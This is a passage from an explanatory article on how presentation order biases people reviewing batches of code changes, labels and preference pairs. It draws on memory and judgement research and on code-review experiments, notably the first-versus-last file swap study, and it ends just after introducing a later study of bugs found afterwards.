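# Order Effects in Human Review of Batched AI Outputs: Code, Labels and Preference Judgements

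## What does it mean for presentation order to bias a review?

Order effects are changes in people's judgements caused by the order in which they see things. They matter for the oversight of artificial intelligence because much of that oversight consists of people working through batches. A developer opens a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a code base, which a reviewer approves or sends back) and finds five changed files, possibly written by a coding model. A labeller, who sorts or grades material for training a model, might have fifty social media posts to mark as hateful or not. Neither can take in the whole batch at once, so they have to review it in some order.

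Presentation order biases a review if the reviewer would have reached a different verdict on an item had it appeared elsewhere in the list, with its content unchanged. This change in verdict is called a position effect. If a developer finds a bug in the first file and none in the fifth, the difference may be due to a position effect, or the fifth file may be clean. We can't observe the effect directly in a single review, because the developer can read each file for the first time in only one position.

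Common review tools such as GitHub and Gerrit sort files alphabetically, as *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) points out, and test files tend to fall towards the end and to draw fewer comments. A count of comments by position therefore mixes the effect of position with the effect of the kind of file usually found there.

A position effect may improve a review. For example, a reviewer who reads an interface before the code that implements it may well judge the implementation more accurately. This is still a position effect, because the verdict depends on the order. To tell whether the effect does harm, someone has to know which verdict was right.

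### Three kinds of position

A file in a pull request usually has only a few possible positions. The files are related, the reviewer can scroll back, and a single decision often covers them all. Most developers start at the top, according to earlier research that Fregnan and colleagues cite, so when files are listed alphabetically, a file's name can determine whether a reviewer reads it before getting tired.

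A labelling session can contain hundreds of items, mostly unrelated, with the same question asked about each. In *The Science of Data Collection*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) compare labellers to survey interviewers, who ask the same question dozens of times, and add that labellers can often choose when to stop. An item's position in a session is therefore tied to practice, boredom and the time of day, which is mostly not true of a file's position in a five-file pull request.

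Labellers compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better, producing a preference label. Developers train a reward model on many such labels to score new responses, then use its scores to train another model. Within each pair, one response appears first and the other second (on many screens, left and right). Pair-position bias is a tendency to prefer the response in one of these positions regardless of content. Each pair also has a position in the labeller's session. If a response appears on the left in the fortieth comparison of the afternoon, both positions might affect whether the labeller prefers it.

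### The serial position curve

Most people who have heard of order effects know them from research on memory. In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described experiments in which he was the only subject. He made up about 2,300 meaningless syllables, drew them at random into lists and read each list aloud at a fixed pace until, given the first syllable, he could recite the rest without hesitating. To test the effect of order, he learned sets of six 16-syllable lists and relearned them a day later, either in the original order or rearranged. Relearning a set in its original order saved him about 420 seconds compared with learning it the first time. He saved 152 seconds when the new order skipped one syllable each time, so that syllables originally two places apart were now adjacent. Skipping seven saved 42 seconds, and shuffling everything between the first and last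 syllables saved 12. Learning a list had linked each syllable to those after it, and the link was weaker the further apart they were.

That finding concerns neighbouring items, whereas the serial position curve plots the chance of recalling an item against its place in the list. The classic data for the curve come from free-recall experiments that the psychologist Bennet Murdock published in 1962. In free recall, people take in a list and then report as much of it as they can, in any order. *First direct evidence of two stages in free recall* (Tarnow, 2016) reanalyses Murdock's data and describes the design. Murdock gave 103 undergraduates lists of common English words. Lists of 10, 15 or 20 words were presented at one word every two seconds, and lists of 20, 30 or 40 at one word a second. Recall began immediately and lasted 90 seconds.

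Plotted against position in the list, recall forms a lopsided U. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* reports that people recall the opening words fairly well (primacy), but that this advantage levels off after the first three or four positions. Recall then stays flat through the middle, which is longer in longer lists. It climbs steeply over roughly the last eight words, ending well above where it started (recency).

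Rehearsal is part of the explanation. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, Rundus and Atkinson observed rehearsal directly and found that people rehearsed the opening words more and were very likely to recall whatever they had rehearsed just before the test. Tarnow attributes the recency effect to how people begin their recall. The first three words they report come from working memory, the small store that holds what a person is using at the moment, and are mostly from the end of the list.

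If people have to do another task before they recall a list, the recency effect disappears but the primacy effect remains. In *Serial Position Functions in General Knowledge*, Kelley, Neath and Surprenant (2015) count this as evidence for an older view that the serial position curve reflects separate short-term and long-term memory stores. They then describe a finding that challenged that view, which is that the recency effect returns when the same 30 seconds of distraction follows every word. They favour a distinctiveness account, in which the end items do well because they have competitors on only one side. In their own experiment, 261 students ordered things such as actors by age and zoo animals by weight. The students did better at both ends than in the middle, although they had no list to remember.

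The U-shaped recall curve is not enough reason to expect trouble in the middle files of a code review, because the reviewer judges each file while it is on the screen and does not have to recall it. The last words of Murdock's lists were recalled well because they were still in working memory when the test began. That advantage does not apply to the last file if the reviewer gives each verdict while looking at the file. A reviewer who has forgotten the first file can scroll up. Distinctiveness does not obviously transfer either, since it concerns telling items apart from each other, whereas the reviewer has to tell a faulty line from a sound one.

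Memory does matter in some review tasks. A reviewer can find a delocalised defect only by relating separate pieces of code, which requires remembering one while reading another. Labellers also partly remember where they set the boundary between labels on earlier items. Neither gives an obvious reason to expect a U-shaped curve.

Attention is a likelier culprit than recall. Fregnan and colleagues borrow from psychology the idea of attention decrement, the tendency to attend less to items that come later in a sequence. The two ideas part company over the last file. On the free-recall pattern it should be among the best reviewed of the five, and on attention decrement it should be the worst. (The words primacy and recency also describe the weight people give to early and late evidence when they form a judgement, for which psychologists have other theories.)

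### Position, carryover and drift

In the simplest kind of position effect, a developer catches a missing check on a boundary value when its file is listed first, but would have missed it if the same file had been listed last.

A carryover effect depends on the item just judged. A mildly rude post that is fortieth in a batch of fifty may look harmless and pass if the thirty-ninth is vicious, but the labeller might have flagged it in the same position after a friendly post. This is contrast, in which the judgement moves away from the previous item; it can also move towards that item, which is assimilation. Eckman and colleagues give an example of each: a very tall person makes others seem shorter, while an unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical. They add that opinions are especially open to such influence, because people often have no settled opinion and form one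 when asked. If so, carryover should affect answers to "which response is more helpful?" more than answers to "is there a bicycle in this photo?"

Session drift is a gradual change in the reviewer during a session. A labeller might flag 12 of the first 25 posts and 8 of the last 25, even though both halves contain the same mix of posts. The direction of drift is hard to predict, since Eckman and colleagues allow that labellers may grow more accurate with experience or may get bored and take shortcuts. An item's position in its batch can also differ from its position in the session. If someone labels three batches of fifty without a break, the first item of the third batch comes after they have already labelled a hundred items.

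Shuffling the posts afresh for each labeller stops any one post from always following the same neighbour and spreads the late positions evenly across the posts, but it does not stop the labellers' judgements from drifting.

### Fewer flags, for two different reasons

Suppose a reviewer flags fewer items late in a batch than early on, though the share of faulty items stays the same. The reviewer may be noticing fewer faults, or may have become more reluctant to flag the ones they notice.

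Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their decision threshold. It treats each item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, usually more if the item is faulty. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, which depends on how much the evidence from the two kinds of item overlaps. The decision threshold is how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging an item. A hit is a flag on a faulty item, and a false alarm is a flag on a sound one. The numbers in this table are invented, with 100 faulty and 100 sound items in each row.

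| | Hits | False alarms | All flags | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the batch | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Late, sensitivity has fallen | 50 | 20 | 70 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Late, threshold has risen | 62 | 8 | 70 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The last two columns assume that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both sorts of item. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on that curve. The threshold, measured upwards from the average sound item, is −z(F). In the top row, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so sensitivity is 1.68 and the threshold is 0.84.

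Flags fall from 100 to 70 in both late rows, so a manager who counts only flags can't tell them apart. Counting both missed faults and false alarms, the reviewer makes 40 mistakes early on. That rises to 70 with lower sensitivity but only to 46 with a higher threshold, although the reviewer then misses 18 more faults than early on. Distinguishing the two requires counting false alarms as well as hits, which means knowing which items were sound. An experimenter who plants a few bugs and counts how many people find them measures hits but not false alarms.

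### Odds ratios and counterbalancing

Studies of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a reviewer found a bug, often report odds instead of percentages because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for such outcomes, works in odds. If p is the probability of finding the bug, the odds are p/(1−p). A reviewer who finds 80 bugs in 100 has odds of 80 to 20, or 4; one who finds 50 has odds of 1. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. For early against late in the table's second row, it is 4; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Late reviewers in that row found 50 bugs where they would have found 80 early, but the ratio for late against early is 0.25. This might be reported as "75% lower odds", which sounds as if they found a quarter as many bugs.

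Even a large difference in results between early and late files doesn't show that position was the cause if the files themselves were different. Counterbalancing separates position from content by showing the same items to different reviewers in different orders. Fregnan and colleagues swapped the first and last of five files between two groups of developers. For one of the two bugs they planted, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last, and the swap lets them attribute that difference to position.

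A pair of responses has only two possible orders, and half the labellers see each. Five files have 120 possible orders, too many for most studies, but five orders are enough to put every file in every position once. These orders can be made by starting with A, B, C, D, E and repeatedly moving the first file to the end. But B then comes straight after A in four of the five orders, so any effect A has on how reviewers judge B stays in the results.

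## When do people favour what comes first, and when what comes last?

When people combine several pieces of evidence into one judgement, the order can change the result even if they remember all the evidence. Either the early or the late evidence can carry more weight.

The classic experiments on primacy are in the psychologist Solomon Asch's *Forming impressions of personality* (1946). Asch read 34 people a list of traits (intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious) and had them write a sketch of the person it described. Another 24 people heard the list in reverse order. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured a "problem", someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities.

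Asch thought that the first words set a direction and that people interpreted the later words to fit it. For example, "critical" sounds like a merit in someone intelligent and a fault in someone envious. In a related experiment, he asked people for synonyms of "calm". Those who had first heard "kind, wise, honest" tended towards gentle words, while those who had heard "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous" tended towards grimmer ones. Asch, with Ebbinghaus in mind, noted that this kind of primacy differs from the kind in memory experiments. He cared more about how the content of the first item affected the items after it than about its place in time.

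He also tried to keep people from forming an impression in a single direction. A new group of 52 heard the first three traits as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, and learned only afterwards that both were the same man. Thirty-two of them had trouble forming an impression of him, mostly because the two halves seemed to contradict each other. Only 9 of 24 people who heard all six traits together had trouble.

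The effect was far from universal. When 24 people heard the list in both orders, 10 said their impression had not changed, and some of them said they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds. Later words could also outweigh earlier ones. In another list, Asch put "evasive" after six mostly flattering traits. Some listeners gave it little weight, but others revised their whole impression because of it.

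Later work supports a modest version of the finding. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, tested whether people favour the first trait because they expect a speaker to put the most important information first. According to *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, Sullivan found a small primacy effect but no evidence for that explanation. *Matters Order* reports strong primacy in three preregistered experiments that measured attitudes indirectly in nearly 900 people. But *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) found that when people watched real behaviour instead of hearing adjectives, their overall impressions matched what they saw in later situations more closely than in earlier ones.

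### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model meant to predict when each pattern would appear. They treated judgement as anchoring and adjustment: a person holds a current belief and moves it up or down as each piece of evidence arrives. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write the rule as

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (sₖ − R)

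Here Cₖ is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the kth item, and Cₖ₋₁ is their belief just before it. The strength of the new item is sₖ, R is the reference point the person measures it against, and wₖ is the weight they give it.

The reference point R depends on the task. In evaluation, people ask whether each item counts for or against a claim, such as "this change is safe to merge", so strength runs from −1 to +1 and R is 0. The weight is Cₖ₋₁ for an unfavourable item and 1 − Cₖ₋₁ for a favourable one. The full model also multiplies each weight by a constant for the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence, but both constants are 1 here. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe the result as a contrast or surprise effect, in which the more strongly people believe something, the more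 they lower their belief after bad news and the less they raise it after good news.

Suppose a reviewer starts at 0.5, undecided about whether a change is safe, and sees one item of strength +0.6 and one of −0.6. If the good item comes first, it adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and raises the belief to 0.8. The bad item then has a weight of 0.8, so it subtracts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and leaves 0.32. In the reverse order, the bad item lowers the belief to 0.2, and the good item, with a weight of 0.8, raises it to 0.68. The same evidence leaves the reviewer leaning towards rejecting the change when the bad item comes last and towards accepting it when the good item does. The later item has more effect because the earlier one moved the belief in the opposite direction, which increased the later item's weight.

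If one item has strength +p and the other −n, the final beliefs from the two orders differ by p × n, whatever the starting belief. In the example, the difference is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Recency should therefore be large when the items conflict sharply and slight when either is weak. It should vanish when all the items point the same way, because each favourable item reduces the remaining doubt by a fixed proportion, and multiplying those proportions gives the same result in any order.

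When people instead estimate a figure, such as a score out of ten for code quality, R is their current belief, and they move part of the way towards each new item, as in a running average. This produces recency even when the items all point in the same direction. For example, someone who starts at 0.5 and always moves halfway to the new item ends at 0.625 after seeing 0.8 and then 0.6, but at 0.675 after seeing 0.6 and then 0.8.

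Hogarth and Einhorn also distinguished between reporting a judgement after each item (step by step) and reporting only one, after the last item (end of sequence). People who report only at the end can form an opinion from the opening evidence and adjust it once for all the rest. That adjustment tends to be too small, which favours what came first. Adjusting only once also requires people to keep all the items in mind, so with complex items they update as they go even when they only have to answer at the end. In long series, however, people become less sensitive to new evidence, which favours primacy. The predictions for mixed evidence are as follows, where "short" means up to about 12 items and "long" means 17 or more.

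| | Judgement after each item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series, simple or complex | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

If the reviewer in the worked example gives the second item only half its normal weight, the good-then-bad order ends at 0.56 and the bad-then-good order at 0.44, so the first item has more influence. The effect changes from recency to primacy when the weight of the second item falls below about 63% of normal.

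The table also partly explains the conflicting results on impressions. The model predicts primacy for Asch's six adjectives because they were a short, simple series with one judgement at the end. Watching someone behave in several situations is more complex, so the model predicts recency.

### One verdict or many

A reviewer who approves or rejects a whole pull request gives one judgement at the end. This judgement is an evaluation, because the reviewer is accepting or refusing a single claim. Source files are complex, so the reviewer probably updates while reading. For a pull request of five files, the model predicts that the last file will count most towards the verdict. For one of twenty files, it predicts that weight will shift towards the first few.

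Giving a separate verdict on each item only loosely matches the step-by-step mode, in which people keep revising one belief about one claim. A labeller marking fifty unrelated posts judges fifty separate claims, and nothing in the equation connects one post to the next. A reviewer who comments on each file in a pull request is in between. The comments are separate, but the reviewer may also be forming an opinion of whoever wrote the code, and the equation could apply to that opinion.

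### How the model has fared

The model's central prediction did well in early tests. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who collect evidence about a company's accounts piece by piece. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when items conflicted, and stronger recency when their values were further apart, as the p × n result would suggest. The recency persisted even after training designed to help people understand the task.

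The updating rule itself has been less accurate. Barnett and colleagues had people judge a contest about the average length of five hidden sticks. One contestant earned money if the judge decided that the average was more than five inches, the other if the judge decided that it was less, and each could show the judge one stick. Under the evaluation rule, a favourable item can never lower a belief. But when a contestant showed a stick only an inch on the favourable side of the midpoint, many judges believed that contestant's case less. On a scale where 50 was neutral, belief in the case averaged 34.7 among the 67% of judges who expected contestants to show their best evidence, and 50.1 among the rest. The judges who lowered their belief had apparently reasoned that a contestant with a better stick would have shown it. A reviewer might likewise trust a pull request less if its only test is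 trivial.

The basic 1992 version fitted these judgements worst of the models Barnett and colleagues compared. A later variant fitted much better because it set R above zero, so that evidence must reach a minimum strength before it counts in favour. The best-fitting model took account of what each person expected the contestants to show. The basic version failed in how it handles a single item, but it correctly predicted the effect of order: when the second contestant replied with an equally strong stick, judges gave the second stick more weight.

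Another difficulty is that the model has no term for experience. In a study of ambiguous tax questions, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that experienced professionals were affected by order but not by the client's preference, while inexperienced ones were affected by the client's preference but not by order. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* also found order effects in a tactical decision task, even after people had correctly learned most of the frequencies involved. These results give little reason to expect that expertise removes order effects.

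The prediction for long series also looks doubtful. In experiments on cause and effect, people typically see a series of cases in which, for example, a medicine first appears to work and then appears not to, and then they judge how strong its effect is. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025) lists several studies that found primacy in such judgements and several that found recency. A general tendency towards primacy would not produce that mixture. The paper also cites evidence that people shift towards recency when a second task loads their working memory. This does fit the model's account of complex items, in which people who can't hold all the evidence in memory update their judgement as they go.

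### Bakers, singers and skaters

Expert judges can favour what comes first even when doing their real job. In the technical challenge of *The Great British Bake Off*, a televised competition for amateur bakers, everyone makes the same dish and the judges rank the results without knowing who made which. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the judges favoured the first dish they tasted. The same bias appeared in other English-language versions of the show, and there was no sign of a recency effect.

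In music and skating contests, by contrast, later performers tended to do better. Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in *Save the Last Dance for Me* (2005) that marks rose with order of appearance in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the world and European figure skating championships. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours (2003) found that finalists who played early in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition, where playing order is drawn at random, tended to finish lower.

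The timing of judgement alone does not seem to explain whether people favour what comes first or last. The bakers' judges rank the dishes after tasting them all, and the belief-adjustment model predicts primacy when people judge a short, simple series at the end. But Eurovision juries have scored after each song in some years and after the last song in others, and Bruine de Bruin found that later acts did better under both systems. A contest of about twenty songs also counts as a long series in the model, which therefore predicts an advantage for the early songs.

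The number of contestants may matter for another reason. In *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, Canic and Pachur (2014) simulated people who carry a current favourite through a sequence and compare each new option with it. They found a sizeable primacy effect only when the sequence was fairly short or people were very inclined to stick with their favourite. In a simplified version where all the options are equally good and the favourite survives each comparison with probability 0.8, the first of five options wins 41% of the time (0.8⁴), compared with 20% if position made no difference. The first of twenty wins only about 1.4% of the time (0.8¹⁹), compared with 5% if position made no difference, while the last still wins 20%. A season of the baking show begins with about a dozen contestants and ends with three, so its sequences are mostly shorter than Eurovision's. Canic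 and Pachur also found that primacy grew and recency shrank when the options varied in quality, and amateur bakes surely do.

A delay before choosing can also reverse the preference. In one experiment in *Human–AI collaboration*, people met two AI agents in turn and chose between them. Those who filled in a questionnaire before choosing were more likely to pick the first agent, while those who chose straight away tended to pick the second.

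Bruine de Bruin's explanation is that judges compare each newcomer with those they have already seen, and so notice what is new about the newcomer. In a song contest, that is often something attractive. In the technical challenge, everyone follows the same recipe, and what sets one dish apart from the last is often a fault, such as a soggy base. That would help later singers and hurt later bakers. This seems the most promising of these explanations because it allows for opposite results in otherwise similar contests, but the baking result could equally come from something specific to tasting, such as a judge's appetite.

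### When the last verdict affects the next

In all these studies, people either combined evidence about one thing or compared competitors. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) studied professionals who decide one case after another, each on its own merits. In three professions, saying yes to one case made people less likely to say yes to the next.

| | Fall in the chance of a yes after a yes | When the fall was larger |
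|---|---|---|
| US asylum judges | 0.5 percentage points | 3.3 points for judges without extreme grant rates, when both cases came on the same day and were of the same legal type |
| Indian loan officers, paid for every approval | 8 points | 23 points for officers with moderate approval rates |
| Baseball umpires calling strikes | 1.5 points | More than twice as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone |

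The asylum figures come from 150,357 decisions by 357 judges. Courts assign cases to judges at random and judges take them in order of arrival, so a judge can't arrange for a weak case to follow a strong one. Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials, a difference of about a fifth of the overall grant rate of 29%.

Court records do not show which asylum decisions were correct, but Chen and colleagues knew which loans in their data had gone on to perform. Experienced officers from commercial banks each reviewed sessions of six old loan applications in random order. Controlling for loan performance barely changed the estimated effect of the previous decision, so the officers were making mistakes and not responding to real differences between files. Under the scheme that paid for every approval, good or bad, the tendency to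 decide the opposite way from the previous case reversed 2.6% of all decisions and 9% of those by moderate officers. When pay depended on accuracy, moderate officers were only 5 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the one before.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random sequence should even itself out quickly. A gambler who has seen three reds at roulette thinks black is due. Likewise, a loan officer who has just approved an application may expect the next one to be worse, even before opening it.

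Such an expectation matters only in close cases. For example, a loan officer who believes that two loans in three are good starts from odds of 2 to 1, and approves any loan more likely to be good than bad. A slightly worrying file multiplies the odds by 0.6, leaving 1.2 to 1, so the officer approves the loan. Just after another approval, the same officer might start from odds of 1.5 to 1. The same file would then lower the odds to 0.9 to 1, and the officer would reject the loan. If a strong file multiplied the odds by 5, the officer would approve the loan from either starting point. This would explain why the effect on umpires was strongest for pitches near the edge of the zone. It may also explain why loan officers who spent longer on a file showed less of the effect, since they had better evidence to weigh against the expectation.

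Asylum judges were 3.7 points less likely to grant an application after a denial followed by a grant than after two denials. A grant followed by a denial made no clear difference. A self-imposed quota could also make people alternate, but it would not explain why the order of the earlier decisions mattered, because a quota depends only on how many approvals someone has already given.

Chen and colleagues could not rule out that people were judging each case by contrast with the previous one. If they were, their decisions should depend on the quality of the previous case as well as the verdict on it. The researchers found no such relation for judges or loan officers, but they admit that their measures of quality were imperfect. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* describes an opposite habit, the "hot hand" belief, common among sports fans, that a player who has scored several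 times running is more likely to score again. A reviewer who has found three bugs may decide that the next file is probably clean, or that the author is careless and there must be more.

### Predictions for someone looking for defects

Suppose a pull request has five files and one contains a bug. On Asch's account, the reviewer's impression of the first file affects how they read the others. If the first file is tidy and well tested, the reviewer may take an odd line in the fourth for a deliberate choice. If the first file is sloppy, the same line looks like a mistake. Moving the buggy file towards the end would therefore make the bug harder to notice when the first file is good, and easier when it is bad.

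The belief-adjustment model applies to bugs that the reviewer has noticed. In a change with five files, a bug in the last file should lower the overall verdict more than one in the first, because the four sound files after the first would restore some confidence. The bug's position matters only if the reviewer is willing to weigh the bug against the merits of the change. A bug that deletes customers' data should block the change wherever it appears.

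If Bruine de Bruin is right about comparison, later files should get harsher treatment, since a reviewer looking for faults will mainly notice what is wrong with each new file. The gambler's fallacy makes a reviewer less likely to flag a file just after flagging another, and more likely to flag one after a run of clean files, wherever those files fall in the batch. It changes the reviewer's threshold for flagging rather than their ability to tell faulty files from clean ones, so it should mostly affect doubtful cases. It should also reverse few verdicts when defects are rare. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the same percentage-point effect reverses about a fifth as many decisions when reviewers flag 5% of files as when they flag half.

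These accounts all concern how people interpret or weigh what they have seen. Attention decrement means that reviewers notice less as they go on, so they are most likely to miss a bug in the fifth file, whatever the first four were like.

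## Do reviewers find fewer defects in files shown later?

Fregnan and colleagues used two methods to look for a decline from earlier to later files. They counted the comments on files at each position in real GitHub pull requests, then ran the experiment in which they swapped the first and last files.

### Comments on real pull requests

The comment data come from 219,476 pull requests in 138 popular Java projects. Only 26,685 of these had review comments from people rather than bots. The researchers focused on pull requests with two to ten files. They counted only the first comment in each discussion, so that a long argument about one line would not look like a thorough review of the file.

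Files shown earlier tended to get more comments, but the correlation was weak. Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.203 between a file's position and its number of comments. The correlation was weaker (−0.152) when the researchers looked only at the code as first submitted, before the review had led to any changes.

A correlation that weak could easily come from the test files near the end of the list. Fregnan and colleagues therefore fitted a hurdle model, which predicts whether a file gets any comments and, if it does, how many. The model controlled for the lines added and deleted, whether the file was a test, and how many people commented on the pull request. Later files were still less likely to get any comments, and those that did got fewer. By the model's estimates, the last of five files had about 24% lower odds of getting any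 comment than the first. (The coefficient is −0.343 for position as a fraction of the list. Going from first to last of five changes that fraction by 0.8, and e^(−0.343 × 0.8) is 0.76.) Being a test file lowered the odds more, by about 51%.

Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* reanalysed the same data and found a steeper decline, of about 16% for each successive file, so the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) also found that later files get fewer comments, with a correlation of −0.121 across 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming tool made by JetBrains. It adjusted for the size of each review but not for the kind of file.

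None of this shows that reviewers miss more bugs in later files. Many comments concern naming or style, and a file may have few comments because it has few defects. Reviewers may also write "fix this everywhere" on an early file and not repeat the comment on later ones, although Fregnan and colleagues found such comments in only eight of the 100 pull requests they checked by hand.

### The same bug, first and last

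For their experiment, Fregnan and colleagues wrote a Java change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted two bugs in it. The corner-case defect was in a function that sets customers' discounts. According to its documentation, members at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code omitted level 2. The missing-break defect was in a function that calculates shipping costs. Without a "break" statement, the program applied the British rate and then also ran the rule for all remaining countries, which doubled the price.

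The researchers randomly assigned developers to one of two file orders. Fifty-six developers saw the corner-case file first and the missing-break file last, and the other 50 saw the reverse. The researchers renamed the files so that both orders looked alphabetical, and ensured that the first and last files did not depend on each other. They asked the developers to review as they normally would and did not mention any bugs. They counted a bug as found only if the developer left a remark near it that clearly described it.

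| | Found when its file was first | Found when its file was last | Odds ratio, first against last | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 | 0.346 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if position had no effect. For the corner case, it is low enough to take the effect seriously, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Calculated from these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.2 to 6.0.

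The experiment was too small to show whether position also affects how often reviewers find the missing break. The interval for this bug runs from 0.7 to 3.1, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one for the corner case. If the true difference were nine percentage points, as in the table, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. Fregnan and colleagues suspect that position matters less for this bug because it takes less thought to spot.

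Every developer had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so the two bugs can also be analysed together. Twenty-six developers found both and 30 found neither. Of the 50 who found exactly one, 34 found the bug in the first file and 16 found the bug in the last. Without a position effect, the split should be roughly even, and one this uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. This is probably the experiment's best evidence that position matters, because it does not depend on choosing the bug with the larger effect.

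When Shape of Code pooled the two bugs in a single model, being in the first file raised a bug's chance of being found about as much as three extra years of Java experience did. The difference between the two bugs was not significant. The model explained almost none of the variation in which developers found which bugs, which is normal for yes-or-no outcomes. Even for the corner-case bug, where the gap was 25 points, position accounted for only about 6% of the variance (the square of the 0.247 correlation).

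The experiment's software also recorded which files were on screen. The first file was visible for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. The gap appeared in both groups, so the contents of the two files can't explain it. But visible time is only a rough guide to reading time. The first file may be on screen while a developer is still working out what the change is about, and two short files can be visible at once.

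### What "64% lower odds" means

Fregnan and colleagues report that developers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner-case bug when it was in the last file rather than the first. The share who found it fell from 61% to 36%, so developers were 41% less likely to find it in the last file.

People often misstate how much more likely reviewers are to find a bug in the first file than in the last. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) says that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely" to be detected, which is close to the right figure, but only by luck. Bacchelli (2022), a co-author of the experiment, said in a talk that developers were "175 percent more likely" to find the bug in the first file. That treats the odds ratio of 2.75 as a ratio of probabilities. If 2.75 were a ratio of probabilities, and 36% of developers found the bug in the last file, then 99% would have found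 it in the first.

### How far the experiment goes

The experiment tested only the first and last positions, with no planted bugs in the middle three files, so it doesn't show whether detection falls steadily down the list or drops only at the end. Detection could be even worse in the middle files than in the last. The result does count against a simple analogy with free recall, in which people remember the last item best.

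The researchers analysed data from 106 of the 372 people who opened the experiment. They kept only people who completed every step, and dropped those who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. Many of the others probably just had a look and left, but some may have got bored partway through. Those are the people most likely to have missed a bug in the last file, so the experiment may understate the effect. The order of the files may also have influenced who gave up, which would be a more serious problem because random assignment would no longer guarantee comparable groups. The two groups did have similar experience and spent similar amounts of time on the review, which is weak evidence against this.

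The files were also short, all in Java and mostly independent of each other. Fregnan and colleagues thought a larger change might produce a stronger effect, but they limited theirs to five files because they expected more people to abandon a longer review. In real changes, files often depend on each other, and a reviewer may need to read the last file to make sense of the first.

Finally, the results include hits but not false alarms, so they don't show whether reviewers were less sensitive to defects in later files or needed more evidence before reporting one. Reviewers spent less time viewing the last file, which suggests lower sensitivity but doesn't prove it.

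### Other experiments on order

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a different kind of change. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) had 92 developers review changes that contained both tests and production code (the code that users run). Some developers saw the tests first and others saw the production code first, and they could switch between the two with a button. The researchers had planted bugs and maintainability issues, such as misleading names, in both the tests and the production code.

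| Average share found | Tests shown first | Production code shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% |
| Maintainability issues in tests | 18% | 13% |
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% |
| Maintainability issues in production code | 8% | 21% |

In all four rows, developers found more defects in whichever code came first, but Spadini and colleagues found statistically significant differences only for bugs in tests and maintainability issues in production code. The difference for bugs in production code is small enough to be chance, which is why the researchers describe reading tests first as a trade-off in which reviewers find more bugs in tests but fewer maintainability issues in production code.

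The comparison measures more than the effect of position. Reviewers who have already read the tests know more about what the production code should do, so the order changes what they know as well as how tired they are. The second half is also hidden behind a button, which makes it easier to skip than a file further down the same page. Both features make it hard to generalize the size of the effect to an ordinary list of files.

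The most realistic experiment measured comments instead of planted bugs. In *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction* (Olewicki, Habchi and Adams, 2024), 29 professional developers completed 55 reviews of real five-file changes from their own company's code. In some reviews, the files that had needed comments or revisions in the original review were listed first. In the others, files were listed alphabetically. Reviewers left 23% more comments when the problem files came first, and their comments were more often on those files. The median review took 11.4 minutes in both orders, so longer reviews don't explain the extra comments.

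In a study of working memory and code review, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli could not reliably conclude whether the order in which reviewers see the parts of a change affects how efficiently they review it.

### Bugs that came to light later

If reviewers miss more bugs in later files, those files should need more repairs afterwards. Rahman and colleagues (September 2026) looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages.

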